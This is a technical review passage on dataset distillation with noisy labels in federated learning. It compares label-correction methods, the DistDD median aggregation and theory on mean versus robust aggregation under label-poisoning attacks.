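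The formula's limit is of little use as a guide to the best size, because accuracy can peak at a much smaller one. For CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, the limit is 300 images per class. *Robust Trajectory Distillation* reports that DATM was most accurate with 50 images per class (45.1%, against 44.4% with 100), and that RCIG's accuracy fell from 36.5% with 10 to 30.7% with 50. The peak clearly depends on the distillation method, which the formula leaves out.

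A second formula estimates the error rate from the outcome of distillation. If a distilled set gives the same accuracy as the whole noisy dataset, then according to Cheng and colleagues it is highly probable that

$$\rho\;\ge\;1-\frac{C\cdot\text{IPC}}{|\mathcal D|}.$$

The formula is wrong as it stands. On CIFAR-10N with 9% errors, DATM with 1,000 images per class scored 83.0%, about the same as the whole dataset's 82.5%. From this, the formula gives an error rate of at least $1-10{,}000/50{,}000$, or 80%, instead of 9%. In the paper's own result at 60% symmetric noise, one image per class was enough to match the whole dataset, so the formula would give at least 99.98%.

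The inequality would hold only if matching a dataset required at least one synthetic image for every correctly labelled original. Distillation is useful because it needs far fewer. A client that used the formula to check its labels would therefore judge good data to be mislabelled whenever distillation worked well.

### Rare examples with correct labels

The compression that removes scattered errors may also remove clean but difficult images, such as those from classes with few members. Cheng and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

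The reasoning is plausible. If 2% of a client's "cat" images are hairless cats and another 2% are mislabelled dogs, both groups are equally rare, and a distilled set of ten images per class has little room for either. Cheng and colleagues similarly explain that distillation did poorly at 9% human error because there was little noise to remove and the compression also discarded good information. At that error rate in the table above, DANCE with 50 images per class scores more than eight points below training on the whole dataset.

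That loss does not show that accuracy falls most on rare images, since distillation lowers accuracy on clean data too. Testing the hypothesis would require measuring accuracy on a rare kind of example before and after distillation, but Cheng and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

### Dropping, relabelling or down-weighting suspect images

Three later methods try to identify wrong labels during distillation. All rely on the tendency of networks to learn correct labels before wrong ones.

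Wu, Liu and colleagues proposed the earliest of the three methods in *Trust-Aware Diversion for Data-Effective Distillation*. It drops suspect images and then tries to recover some of them. While the teacher network trains, the method records the loss on each image and fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses, one for low values and one for high. An image's confidence is the probability that it belongs to the low-loss group, and the method trusts the image if its confidence is above the average for images with the same label. Using a separate average for each class keeps hard classes from losing most of their images, and the averages change as the network improves.

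The teacher then trains only on trusted images, and an extra term in its loss function limits the effect of any wrong labels that remain. The student matches the teacher's trajectory in the usual way, so wrong labels also have less effect on the synthetic images.

Relabelling begins with a few synthetic images that serve as anchors. They are distilled from only the earliest part of training (the first four epochs, for example), before the network has learned many of the wrong labels. A separate network, trained without labels, turns all images into features. Trusted images whose features lie close to the anchors of their class are treated as the most reliable. Each untrusted image takes its new label from the reliable images it most resembles and rejoins the trusted data. The two stages then repeat.

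Wu and colleagues switched parts of the method on and off, which allows a comparison of exclusion with repair at the level of single images. They added the parts to DATM, with 50 images per class on CIFAR-10 and asymmetric noise:

| Parts in use | Accuracy at 20% noise | Accuracy at 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| DATM alone | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| Dropping | 69.4 | 65.1 |
| Dropping and relabelling | 69.3 | 67.6 |
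| Dropping and the extra loss term | 70.7 | 67.3 |
| All three | 72.4 | 70.7 |

Dropping suspect images accounts for most of the gain. Relabelling adds 2.5 to 3.4 points at the higher error rate. At 20%, it adds 1.7 points with the extra loss term and nothing without it. The smaller gain at 20% makes sense because there are fewer mislabelled images to recover, while each mistaken correction does just as much harm.

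Kim and Song's method also sorts images by loss, but it changes the distillation objective as well. Matching one class at a time ignores what distinguishes the classes. *Dataset Condensation with Contrastive Signals*, by Lee, Chun and colleagues, had found that this can make gradient matching worse than choosing real images at random when much of the data's content is irrelevant to the task. Kim and Song restore the contrast between classes and use it to counter label errors.

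Their method, Robust Dataset Condensation, adds up each image's loss over many epochs and again fits two bell curves, this time to the logarithms of the totals. Images that probably belong to the low-loss group keep their labels. For the others, the network's own prediction becomes the new label if its probability exceeds 0.95. The kept and relabelled images together form a "golden set". The network still trains on the remaining images, but without their labels.

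The synthetic images have fixed labels that are right by definition, so the method can safely pull images of one class together and push different classes apart. For an image $i$ with features $f_i$, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(f_i\cdot f_p/T)}{\sum_{a}\exp(f_i\cdot f_a/T)},$$

where $P_i$ is the set of other images with the same label, $a$ runs over all the images in the comparison, and $T=0.07$ controls how strongly the nearest images dominate. The loss is small when the image lies close to its own class and far from the others.

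Ten synthetic images per class are too few for this to work well. The method therefore blends each synthetic image (75%) with a golden one (25%) and compares the blend with both sets. In tests with 10 images per class and 40% asymmetric noise, IDM alone reached 30.6%. Training the network on the golden set and adding contrast among the synthetic images raised this to 35.2%, and blending in golden images raised it to 41.4%.

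The golden set still contains wrong labels. According to Kim and Song's supplementary material, with 40% asymmetric noise the method kept about 32,000 CIFAR-10 images as clean, of which 82% had correct labels. It relabelled about 12,000 more, also with 82% accuracy. Roughly 18% of the golden set's labels are therefore wrong, down from 40%. The method also classed about a tenth of the 30,000 correctly labelled images as suspect, and some of these may be the rare examples that a joint dataset most needs.

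*Robust Trajectory Distillation* neither drops nor relabels images when it trains the main teacher networks. It gives each image a weight. One part of the weight depends on the epoch $t^{\text{learn}}_i$ at which the teacher first classifies image $i$ according to its label, and the epoch $t^{\text{forget}}_i$ at which the teacher later gets it wrong again:

$$s_i=0.6\,\frac{t^{\text{learn}}_i}{\max_j t^{\text{learn}}_j}+0.4\left(1-\frac{t^{\text{forget}}_i}{\max_j t^{\text{forget}}_j}\right),\qquad \text{weight}=1-s_i.$$

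If both maxima are 50 epochs, an image learned at epoch 5 and forgotten at epoch 45 has weight 0.90. An image learned at epoch 30 and forgotten at epoch 35 has weight 0.52, more than half as much as the first. The paper describes images with a high $s_i$ as either noisy or difficult, and the score cannot separate the two.

The other part of the weight comes from the image's neighbours, the ten images with the most similar features. This part is high if the network's predictions for the neighbours agree with the image's label. The weight is based on the forgetting score at the start of training and shifts gradually towards the neighbours. By default the method trains 100 teachers, each with a different final balance between the two parts.

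It then selects the 60% of images that look most reliable, trains the teacher on them for a few more epochs, and saves the result as a second target. The synthetic images match the original teacher with a weight of 0.9 and this cleaner version with a weight of 0.1. A weight of 1.0 on the cleaner target mostly reduced accuracy at 20% symmetric noise.

### Results on asymmetric noise

All three methods recover some of the accuracy lost to patterned errors. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class and nominally 40% asymmetric noise. "Base method" is the distillation method that each study tried to improve.

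| Study | Share of all labels wrong | Base method, clean labels | Base method, noisy labels | Corrected method, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (base DATM) | 16% | 76.1 | 55.0 | 70.7 |
| Kim and Song (base IDM) | 40% | 60.2 | 34.9 | 55.6 |
| *Robust Trajectory Distillation* (base DATM) | 20% | no result | 64.0 | 67.0 |

The shares differ because each study defined asymmetric noise differently. Kim and Song changed labels in all ten classes. *Robust Trajectory Distillation* follows the convention of changing labels in five classes. Wu and colleagues relabelled cats as dogs but not dogs as cats, so only four classes were affected.

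The scores in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because plain DATM, with the same small network, scored 55.0% in one study and 64.0% in another, even though the first study had fewer wrong labels. That nine-point gap is larger than the difference between the two corrected versions. The gain within each study is more informative. Wu and colleagues' method recovered about 74% of the accuracy that DATM lost to the wrong labels, and Kim and Song's recovered about 82% of what IDM lost.

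Kim and Song also tested cleaning the dataset before distilling it, using DivideMix, an established method for training on noisy labels. With 40% symmetric noise, cleaning first worked almost as well as their own method (59.3% against 59.6%, with 50 images per class). With 40% asymmetric noise, it reached only 38.6%, against 55.6% for their method. Their method had no advantage on the harder CIFAR-100 with 10 images per class, where both approaches scored 15.6% on asymmetric noise and cleaning first scored higher on symmetric noise (19.9% against 17.6%).

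Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-100, but only with symmetric noise. With 10 images per class and 40% noise, the base method ATT scored 32.6%. Cleaning the data before distillation raised this to 36.5% with the better of two cleaning methods, and Trust-Aware Diversion raised it to 41.5%. At 20% noise, one of the cleaning methods produced a slightly worse distilled set than no cleaning.

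For small distilled sets, the choice of distillation method can matter more than the correction. *Robust Trajectory Distillation* reports mixed results under asymmetric noise, although it describes its approach as consistently superior there. With 40% asymmetric noise, unmodified DANCE reached 66.1% accuracy with 10 images per class and 69.5% with 50, while the corrected method reached 58.7% and 67.0%. The corrected method did better only for larger sets. With 1,000 images per class it reached 75.0%, about four points above training on the whole noisy dataset. With 40% symmetric noise, it was 15 points above at that size.

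### What correction costs when the labels are already right

A client rarely knows how many of its labels are wrong, so it needs a method that does no harm to good data. Only Kim and Song measured this directly:

| Base method and images per class | Base method alone | Cleaned first | Robust Dataset Condensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, 10 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| IDM, 50 | 60.2 | 60.2 | 60.8 |
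| Acc-DD (gradient matching), 10 | 57.2 | 57.9 | 61.0 |
| MTT (trajectory matching), 10 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| DATM, 10 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 41.6 |

On clean CIFAR-10, Kim and Song's method improved four of the five results and lowered the DATM result by about one point. The improvements may have little to do with label correction. Kim and Song attribute them to the contrastive loss, which helps separate the classes even when no label is wrong, and to errors in the original CIFAR labels.

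Cleaning the data before distillation was riskier. On Tiny-ImageNet with its original labels and 10 images per class, it cut IDM's accuracy from 7.1% to 0.5%, the same as random guessing among 200 classes. A failure this bad would ruin a client's contribution, and the client might not notice without a correctly labelled test set.

Wu and colleagues report clean-data scores only for the unmodified base methods, not for Trust-Aware Diversion. The design suggests that the method would do somewhat worse than them on clean data. It trusts images whose confidence is above the class average, and unless all the confidences are equal, some must fall below it. Even a perfectly labelled class would therefore lose images until the relabelling stage restored them, and it might restore some with the wrong label.

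*Robust Trajectory Distillation* includes no test with clean labels either. Its lowest error rate is 9%, on CIFAR-10N, where the method beat plain DATM by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Soft weights are probably safer on clean data than excluding images outright, though a difficult image with a correct label still loses influence.

Correcting for wrong labels also adds computing time. With 50 images per class, *Robust Trajectory Distillation* took 25 hours on one graphics card, compared with 17 for DATM. With 10 images per class on CIFAR-10N, Kim and Song's method took 14 hours, compared with 12 for distillation alone and 19 for cleaning followed by distillation.

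### What clients can use on their own data

A client can run any of these methods before it contributes to a joint dataset. In a pooling scheme, the client's own distillation already removes some scattered errors, and the corrected methods remove more. With gradient sharing, the client could drop, relabel or down-weight suspect images before it computes its per-class gradients. The server cannot run these methods itself, because they need the loss or the features of every original image. It can only apply related ideas to what it receives, such as by relabelling pooled synthetic images.

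The results on symmetric noise come from balanced datasets, and uneven data can reverse them. Suppose a client has 50 cats and 1,000 dogs, and 40% of its labels change at random to one of nine other classes. About 30 cats keep their label, and about 44 dogs are now labelled "cat". Dogs are then the largest group among the images labelled "cat", so distillation will treat dog features as the common pattern and the real cats as the exception. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, cats would remain the largest group until the error rate reached 90%, but for this client the limit is 31%. Splits this uneven are routine in federated learning experiments.

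Fitting two bell curves to the losses, or relabelling an image from the network's prediction, requires enough examples for the network to learn each class, but a small client may hold only 20 images of a class.

Settings that suit one kind of error may not suit another. Kim and Song's supplementary material lists different weights for one term of the loss function, depending on the dataset and on the type and rate of noise. On CIFAR-10, the weight is zero for 40% asymmetric noise and 25 for 40% symmetric noise. Experimenters can choose the right weight because they added the noise themselves, but a hospital with an unreliable annotator wouldn't know which type or rate of noise it has.

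None of these methods protects the server from an attacker. In all four studies, the errors are set in advance and do not adapt to the filter. A malicious client can skip the cleaning step, because that step runs on the client's own machine. It can also mislabel consistently. If it labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat", a network learns the swapped labels as easily as the true ones, so no image has an unusual loss for the filter to detect.

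An honest client can be in nearly the same position. If its annotator swaps cats and dogs more than half the time, most of its images labelled "cat" are dogs, and the real cats among them have the high losses. The cleaning methods would then discard or relabel the correct examples, leaving a larger share of the labels wrong. That client's labels alone don't reveal the mistake, but comparing its cats and dogs with other clients' could.

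## DistDD: a median over the clients' gradients

A server that receives gradients from many clients can compare them without seeing any image. Wang and Wang tried a simple version of this in DistDD, their gradient-sharing system, where the server keeps the median of the clients' values for each gradient coordinate. There seems to be no other published test of a median in joint distillation.

### One round of DistDD

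DistDD follows the gradient-sharing design described earlier, in which clients return one gradient per class and the server adjusts its synthetic images to match. A random subset of clients, half of them by default, takes part in each round. The server sums their gradients for each class, $G_c=\sum_i g_{i,c}$, where $g_{i,c}$ is client $i$'s gradient for class $c$, and uses the sum as the target for that class's synthetic images. It then updates the network weights for the next round. With ten classes, a client uploads ten gradients per round, each as large as the network.

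Wang and Wang's text and pseudocode differ on how the server updates the network's weights. In the text, the server trains the network on the synthetic images, as Zhao and colleagues do, but in the pseudocode it uses the clients' summed gradients. The choice affects how much harm wrong labels do, because mislabelled examples make up a larger share of the gradient as the network becomes more accurate. A network that learns from the clients' real data should become more accurate than one trained on synthetic images, so wrong labels should have more influence.

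The server replaces the sum of the clients' gradients with their coordinate-wise median to protect against mislabelling. The result can be a vector that no client sent. If three clients send $(1,5,2)$, $(2,1,6)$ and $(6,2,1)$, the median is $(2,2,2)$.

Replacing the sum of the clients' gradients with their median can also change the length of the target. This makes no difference if the matching distance depends only on direction, as in Zhao and colleagues' method. But Wang and Wang's convergence proof uses the squared distance between the gradients, which also depends on their length. The sum of ten similar gradients is about ten times as long as their median, so with that distance, an experiment that replaces the sum with the median changes both how the gradients are combined and how long the target is.

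### The mislabelling experiment

Wang and Wang tested mislabelling on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. Their default setting has 20 clients, of which ten take part in each round, and runs for 500 rounds to produce 100 synthetic images per class. They varied the mislabelled portion from 0 to 1 and compared four methods:

- federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard form of federated training, with no defence;
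- gradient matching by each client on its own data;
- DistDD with the sum;
- DistDD with the median.

In the published curves, clients that distilled alone lost accuracy as the mislabelled portion grew. When DistDD summed the clients' gradients, it resisted the mislabelling to some extent, which Wang and Wang attribute to the variety of its clients. With the median, it stayed accurate even when mislabelling was widespread, and it outperformed FedAvg.

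The comparison with FedAvg doesn't show that distillation helps, because only DistDD had a defence. A server can apply the same median to ordinary federated updates, and testing FedAvg that way would have separated the effect of the median from that of distillation. The comparison with clients working alone is also weak, because each client had about a twentieth of the data and DistDD would probably have done better even with perfect labels.

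### A few bad clients, or some bad labels everywhere?

Wang and Wang introduce the experiment as a test with different portions of mislabelling clients, but in their detailed description every client has a portion of wrong labels, and the errors follow the same pattern across clients. As in the ten-client example, the median should help in the first case but not in the second.

More generally, let $a$ be the average gradient on correctly labelled examples of a class, $b$ the average gradient on mislabelled ones, and $\rho$ the mislabelled portion. Ignoring random variation between clients, the two designs give:

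| Design | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A portion $\rho$ of clients mislabel everything | $(1-\rho)a+\rho b$ | $a$ if $\rho<\tfrac12$, $b$ if $\rho>\tfrac12$ |
| Every client mislabels a portion $\rho$ of its data | $(1-\rho)a+\rho b$ | $(1-\rho)a+\rho b$ |

The mean is the same in both designs, so the curve for plain DistDD cannot show which one Wang and Wang used. In the second design, the median is also slightly less reliable than the mean. If there are many clients and their values are normally distributed around the common value, the variance of the median is about 1.57 times that of the mean.

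A median could help in two exceptional cases even when every client has wrong labels. The first is when batches are very small. A batch of $B$ examples contains no errors with probability $(1-\rho)^B$, and if most batches are free of errors, so is the median. At an error rate of 10%, this requires batches of six examples or fewer, whereas training batches usually hold dozens.

The other exception is an uneven spread of errors across clients. Suppose seven of ten clients have 5% wrong labels and three have 60%. The average error rate is 21.5%, but the median follows the seven clients with few errors. Wang and Wang's description is consistent with such a spread, which would explain their result. Their experiment would then be much closer to a test of a few bad clients than of widespread mislabelling.

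Even with a few bad clients, the median protects less than the 50% limit suggests, because only half the clients take part in each round. Mislabellers who are a minority of the 20 can by chance be a majority of the ten. The table gives the probabilities for a random draw:

| Mislabelling clients, out of 20 | Rounds in which they are the majority | Rounds in which they are exactly half |
|---|---|---|
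| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 24% |
| 10 | 33% | 34% |
| 12 | 68% | 24% |

When a round's clients split evenly between correct and wrong labels, the median lies midway between a correct value and a wrong one. If eight of the 20 clients mislabel, the median is wrong in about 42 of the 500 rounds and midway in about another 120. Accuracy should therefore begin to fall well before half the clients are bad. If all 20 took part in every round, the median would stay correct until half of them mislabelled.

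### Why no rule can rescue a portion near 1

Other aggregation rules can also fail when more than half the clients are bad. *Giskard* (2026), a study of private and robust collaborative learning, defines robust aggregation only for cases where fewer than half the clients are bad.

Suppose every client swaps the labels of 70% of its cats and dogs. The server then receives the same gradients as if the clients had swapped only 30% and the words "cat" and "dog" had traded meanings. An aggregation rule uses only the gradients, not the meanings of the words, so it must return the same images in both situations. The images labelled "cat" can be correct in only one of the two situations, so no rule can succeed at both 30% and 70%.

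At a portion of 1, each client's data is consistent and only the class names are wrong. The distilled images could be excellent, but a model trained on them would label cats as dogs. With this kind of error, accuracy on correctly labelled test data therefore cannot stay high over the whole range from 0 to 1. Either Wang and Wang's claim of robustness applies only to part of the range, or their errors did not follow the consistent pattern they describe.

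The server needs outside information to tell these situations apart, such as a small set of examples with trustworthy labels. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025), a paper on federated training, cites FLTrust as a defence that assumes the server has such a set.

For swapped classes, a few such examples would be enough to fix even the extreme case. The server could train a model on the distilled images, find that it classifies the trusted cat images as dogs, and swap the two labels. The hardest case is when half the labels are swapped, because the images labelled "cat" and those labelled "dog" then contain the same mixture, and swapping the labels changes nothing.

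### The median identifies nobody

Wang and Wang say that mislabelling requires methods that detect mislabelling clients and discard their gradients. The median they then introduce does neither. It chooses a middle value separately for each coordinate, and a client with bad labels still supplies or influences many of these values. For instance, mislabelled dog images may give much the same values as cat images in coordinates that respond to fur.

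DistDD takes a separate median for each class, so a client that mislabels cats keeps its full influence on the synthetic dogs. This is an advantage over exclusion, which in the ten-client example discarded the three mislabellers' correctly labelled dogs along with their mislabelled images.

Wang and Wang's tests of partial participation suggest that losing clients lowers accuracy. With 20 clients and 500 rounds, DistDD needed 80% of them in each round to match the accuracy of full participation. Below 50%, it fell markedly behind clients that distilled alone. A client that randomly misses a round can return later, but permanent exclusion removes its data altogether, which could be worse if no other client holds similar examples.

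The disadvantage is that the median doesn't identify whose labels need correcting. A hospital with a careless annotator therefore gets no warning, and even its correctly labelled cat images have little influence as long as its gradients for that class lie far from the median.

The server could look for such a client by recording how far each client's gradient for a class lies from the median and adding up the distances over many rounds. Chance differences between batches would tend to average out, while a client with consistently wrong labels would continue to stand out. An honest client with rare cats would also stand out, so the server would still have to query a client about its labels before excluding it. Wang and Wang did not test this kind of detector.

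### What uneven data costs without the median

Wang and Wang measured the effect of uneven data in a separate experiment with correct labels, 50 clients and no median. The table gives their accuracies in per cent for 100 synthetic images per class. A Dirichlet parameter of 1 gives the most even split they tried, and 0.1 gives the least even.

| Dataset | DistDD at 1 | DistDD at 0.1 | Fall | FedAvg at 1 | FedAvg at 0.1 | Fall |
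|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.9 | 84.0 | 12.9 | 98.8 | 92.5 | 6.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.1 | 72.5 | 17.6 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.2 | 57.3 | 20.9 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 20.4 |

They conclude that DistDD handles very uneven data less well than FedAvg. The figures support this only for MNIST, because both methods lost about the same amount on the other two datasets. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that keeps each client's model close to the shared one, lost less on all three and still reached 72.1% on CIFAR-10 at 0.1.

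The fall is larger than one might expect from the design. A Dirichlet split changes only how many cats each client has, and DistDD handles each class separately, so honest clients' cat gradients should be the same on average, however uneven the split.

One likely cause of the fall is that the sum gives every client equal weight. If a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images is split among 50 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, about 26 clients are expected to get no images of the class, seven to get between one and ten, and 17 to get nearly all the images. Those seven clients have fewer than 30 images between them, about 0.5% of the class, but supply seven of the 24 gradients, or 29%. The target that the synthetic images must match therefore depends heavily on those few images.

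Weighting clients by the number of examples they hold would correct this, but the server would have to trust the numbers they report. An attacker could then gain influence by overstating its number, which equal weights prevent.

Some of the scores are also surprisingly high. With 50 images per class and a parameter of 1, DistDD reached 75.2% on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues' original method reached 53.9% with the same number of images, even though it had all the data on one machine. The gap may depend on which of the two versions of the network update was used. If the server updates the network with the clients' gradients and the final test starts from those weights, the accuracy partly reflects ordinary federated training. Wang and Wang report the accuracy of a model trained on the synthetic images, but that training could have started from the server's weights. The same doubt would apply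 to the mislabelling curves.

### The median on uneven data

Wang and Wang never report the median's accuracy on uneven data. Their experiments on uneven splits compare DistDD with FedAvg, with gradient matching on the pooled data and with clients distilling alone, but always sum the clients' gradients instead of taking the median. DistDD therefore has one test of how much the median helps and none of how much it harms honest clients.

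Using a median could lower DistDD's accuracy considerably, as it did by 18 points in Karimireddy and colleagues' federated training on unevenly split digits. But that median combined updates from clients that held different digits. DistDD compares gradients only within a class, such as cats, which removes much of the disagreement between clients. The median could even be better than the sum on Dirichlet splits, because it limits the influence of clients whose gradient comes from one or two unusual photographs.

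If a client sends zeros for a class it doesn't have, those zeros count towards the median, although they would add nothing to a sum. At a parameter of 0.1, about half the clients hold no images of a given CIFAR-10 class, so in many rounds more than half the participants would send zeros for it. The median would then be zero in every coordinate, and the server would have no gradient to match for that class.

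Leaving out the clients that lack the class solves this, but then fewer bad clients are needed for a majority. If ten clients take part and only five have cat data, three mislabelling clients can control the median.

The median is more likely to harm honest clients when their examples of a class look different from other clients' examples, as with the clinic that has a different scanner. Experiments that use only Dirichlet splits cannot show this harm. *ProDiGy* (2025), a study of robust federated training, tests the median under both kinds of unevenness. It splits CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and also uses FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters whose appearance varies between clients. A comparable test of DistDD would run the sum and the median on both datasets, first with correct labels and then with some clients mislabelling their data.

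The median can also be adapted to uneven data. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), which also concerns federated training, the server adds synthetic updates to the clients' updates before it takes a median or trimmed mean. The enlarged set varies less, which suits these rules better. This might not preserve a rare kind of cat in a distilled dataset, however, because making the set more uniform may also give rare examples less weight.

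### What the convergence proof covers

Wang and Wang prove convergence in two parts, neither of which supports the claim that the median protects against wrong labels. The first part concerns federated training with averaging. It assumes that each client's loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, and that the clients' gradients differ from the overall gradient by at most $\zeta$. The resulting bound on the error includes the term

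$$18\,\tau^2\eta^2L\,\zeta^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the number of training steps a client takes per round, $\eta$ is the step size and $L$ measures how quickly the gradients can change. More uneven data means a larger $\zeta$ and so a larger possible error, but the server can make this term as small as it likes by reducing the step size.

That argument fails for a median because the median of the clients' gradients, unlike their average, generally isn't the gradient of their average loss. In the earlier example of three clients with different targets, training on the median stopped at the wrong value, and smaller steps would have stopped there too. The first part of the argument also requires a convex loss, which a neural network doesn't have, so it doesn't strictly apply even to DistDD with the sum.

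The second part treats the clients' combined gradient as a fixed target and shows that the mismatch with the synthetic gradient shrinks if the server takes small enough steps. Here Wang and Wang assume the mismatch is a convex function of the synthetic images, which is unlikely for a neural network. In practice the target also changes, because the network is updated after every round.

This part of the proof could also apply to the median, because it doesn't depend on how the server obtained the target. For the same reason, it offers no protection against wrong labels. If the target comes from dogs mislabelled as cats, the proof shows only that the synthetic cat images get better at matching that target.

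### Later work keeps the gradients and drops the median

Since 2025, several groups have used the same basic design, in which clients send per-class gradients and the server fits synthetic data to them. They developed it to cope with uneven data, and those that describe how the server combines the gradients say it averages them.

The method most similar to DistDD is FedGM, from *Rethinking Federated Graph Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for graphs, which are networks of connected items such as scientific papers that cite one another. Each client first distils its own graph, and the server pools the results. Over many rounds, the server then refines the pooled data so that its gradients for each class match those from the clients' real graphs. This second stage raised average accuracy on six datasets from 72.9% to 74.6%. The server weights each client by its number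 of distilled items in the class, which avoids DistDD's equal weighting but gives larger clients more influence. Zhang and colleagues did not test FedGM with wrong labels.

Other groups match gradients to obtain synthetic features instead of whole examples. *FedHPro* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) averages each class only over the clients that hold it, so clients without the class don't dilute the average with zeros. *GTAFL* (2026) applies a similar method to medical images in which some conditions are much rarer than others. The server averages the clients' gradients for each class, then retrains the model's final layers on synthetic features fitted to those averages. A client that mislabels a rare condition could do particular damage here, since few other clients would hold correct examples to outweigh it.

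*Federated Learning on Virtual Heterogeneous Data with Local-Global Dataset Distillation* combines both main forms of distillation. Clients use distribution matching to make their own synthetic data, and federated gradient matching produces a shared set that helps reconcile the differences between them.

None of this work repeats Wang and Wang's mislabelling experiment, and no one else appears to have published a replication. Li and colleagues cite DistDD as an earlier method, but their experiments compare pooling with joint distillation and do not use a median.

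## When plain averaging beats robust aggregation under label poisoning

Gradient-sharing systems that average their clients' gradients, rather than using a robust rule, may lose less protection than it seems. In federated training, the mean can beat the median and other robust rules when data differs greatly between clients and bad clients can change only labels. When clients have similar data, the theory favours the robust rules.

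### What the median and trimmed mean guarantee on similar data

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved guarantees for both rules in federated training. They assume that each of $n$ clients holds $N$ examples from the same distribution and that a fraction $\delta$ of the clients may send anything at all. If the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped and nowhere flat), training with the trimmed mean ends at a distance from the best model of order

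$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The median adds a term of order $1/N$. No method can improve on the trimmed mean's rate. However, the server must trim at least a fraction $\delta$ from each end, so it needs an upper limit on the number of bad clients. The median works without one.

With ten clients, 500 examples each and one bad client, the attack adds about 0.0045 to the error and ordinary sampling adds about 0.014. Both shrink as clients collect more data, because honest clients' gradients then differ less and a bad client must send a gradient closer to theirs to avoid detection.

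Yin and colleagues tested the mean, median and trimmed mean on MNIST, divided at random among the clients. Bad clients changed every label $y$ to $9-y$ but otherwise followed the protocol. With two bad clients out of 40, a linear classifier reached 76.8% accuracy under the mean, 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean, compared with 88.0% under the mean without bad clients. With one bad client in ten, a convolutional network reached 77.3% under the mean, 87.4% under the median and 90.7% under the trimmed mean, compared with 94.3% without an attack.

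These guarantees rely on the differences between clients' gradients shrinking as $N$ grows, which doesn't happen when the data is uneven. Two hospitals with different patients send different gradients however many images they collect. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) concludes that severely uneven data can substantially reduce the accuracy of models trained with robust aggregation.

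### Two distances that decide which rule is better

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, analyse federated training in which poisoned clients may change any number of their labels but otherwise follow the protocol. Let $f$ be the honest clients' average loss, and $f_i$ the loss of client $i$ on its own data, wrong labels included. Two distances between gradients matter:

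$$\xi=\max_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla f_i-\nabla f\|,\qquad A=\max_{i\ \text{poisoned}}\|\nabla f_i-\nabla f\|.$$

The first, $\xi$, measures how uneven the honest data is. The second, $A$, measures how far wrong labels can push a client's gradient from the honest average. Both bounds must hold for all network weights. The proof also assumes that the loss has a lower limit, that its gradient changes at a limited rate and that gradients from random samples have limited variance. The loss need not be convex.

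The effect of poisoned clients on the mean follows from simple arithmetic. If a fraction $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, then

$$\text{mean of all gradients}-\text{honest mean}=\delta\,(\text{poisoned mean}-\text{honest mean}),$$

so the error is at most $\delta A$. For a robust rule, Peng and colleagues define a constant $\rho$ such that the result is never farther than $\rho$ times the largest honest deviation from the honest mean. Its error is then at most $\rho\xi$.

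These errors accumulate over training. After many steps, the average squared gradient of the honest loss, which would be zero at an optimum, is at most about

$$15\,\delta^2A^2\ \text{ for the mean}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 15\,\rho^2\xi^2\ \text{ for a robust rule}.$$

The remaining terms vanish as training continues. Peng and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm that treats all clients alike, there are datasets on which the average squared gradient is at least $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)/8$. The proof uses the same kind of argument as the example of rare cats.

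When $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, the mean therefore achieves the best possible dependence on $\delta$ and $A$, though the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of 120. The mean's bound also holds when most clients are poisoned, whereas a robust rule has no guarantee once half of them are. But the mean's bound allows a very large error at $\delta=0.9$, so it doesn't make the mean safe against a mislabelling majority.

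### Why changing labels does limited damage

A label enters the last-layer gradient $(p-e_c)h^\top$ only through the one-hot vector $e_c$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $h$ is the feature vector. Changing the label from $b$ to $c$ shifts the gradient by $(e_b-e_c)h^\top$, which has length $\sqrt2\,\|h\|$ whatever the network predicts. An attacker who can only relabel images can choose among a few directions for this shift but cannot increase its length. An attacker who can send arbitrary gradients can make them as large as they like, so $A$ is unbounded and there is no guarantee for the mean.

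Peng and colleagues prove an upper bound on $A$ for softmax regression, a one-layer classifier in which $h$ is the image itself. With $C$ classes and non-negative pixel values, $A$ is at most $2\sqrt C$ times the length of the longest of the clients' average images. They also show that $\xi$ cannot be small if each honest client holds one class that no other honest client has. With nine such clients, ten classes and average images of similar length, their inequalities imply that $A$ is at most 7.9 times $\xi$.

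For deeper networks, they measured the two distances but did not prove a limit. In their experiments, $A$ stayed bounded and was close to $\xi$ when each client held a single class.

### Where the better rule changes

The mean has the smaller bound when $A/\xi<\rho/\delta$. Peng and colleagues derive $\rho$ for the trimmed mean and two other robust rules. Centered clipping starts from a reference point, shortens any contribution that lies too far from it and averages the results. FABA repeatedly discards the contribution farthest from the current average, then averages the rest. For ten clients and a network with many weights, their formulas give these limits on $A/\xi$:

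| Poisoned clients | Against FABA | Against the trimmed mean | Against centered clipping | Against the best conceivable robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 15.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 1.67 |
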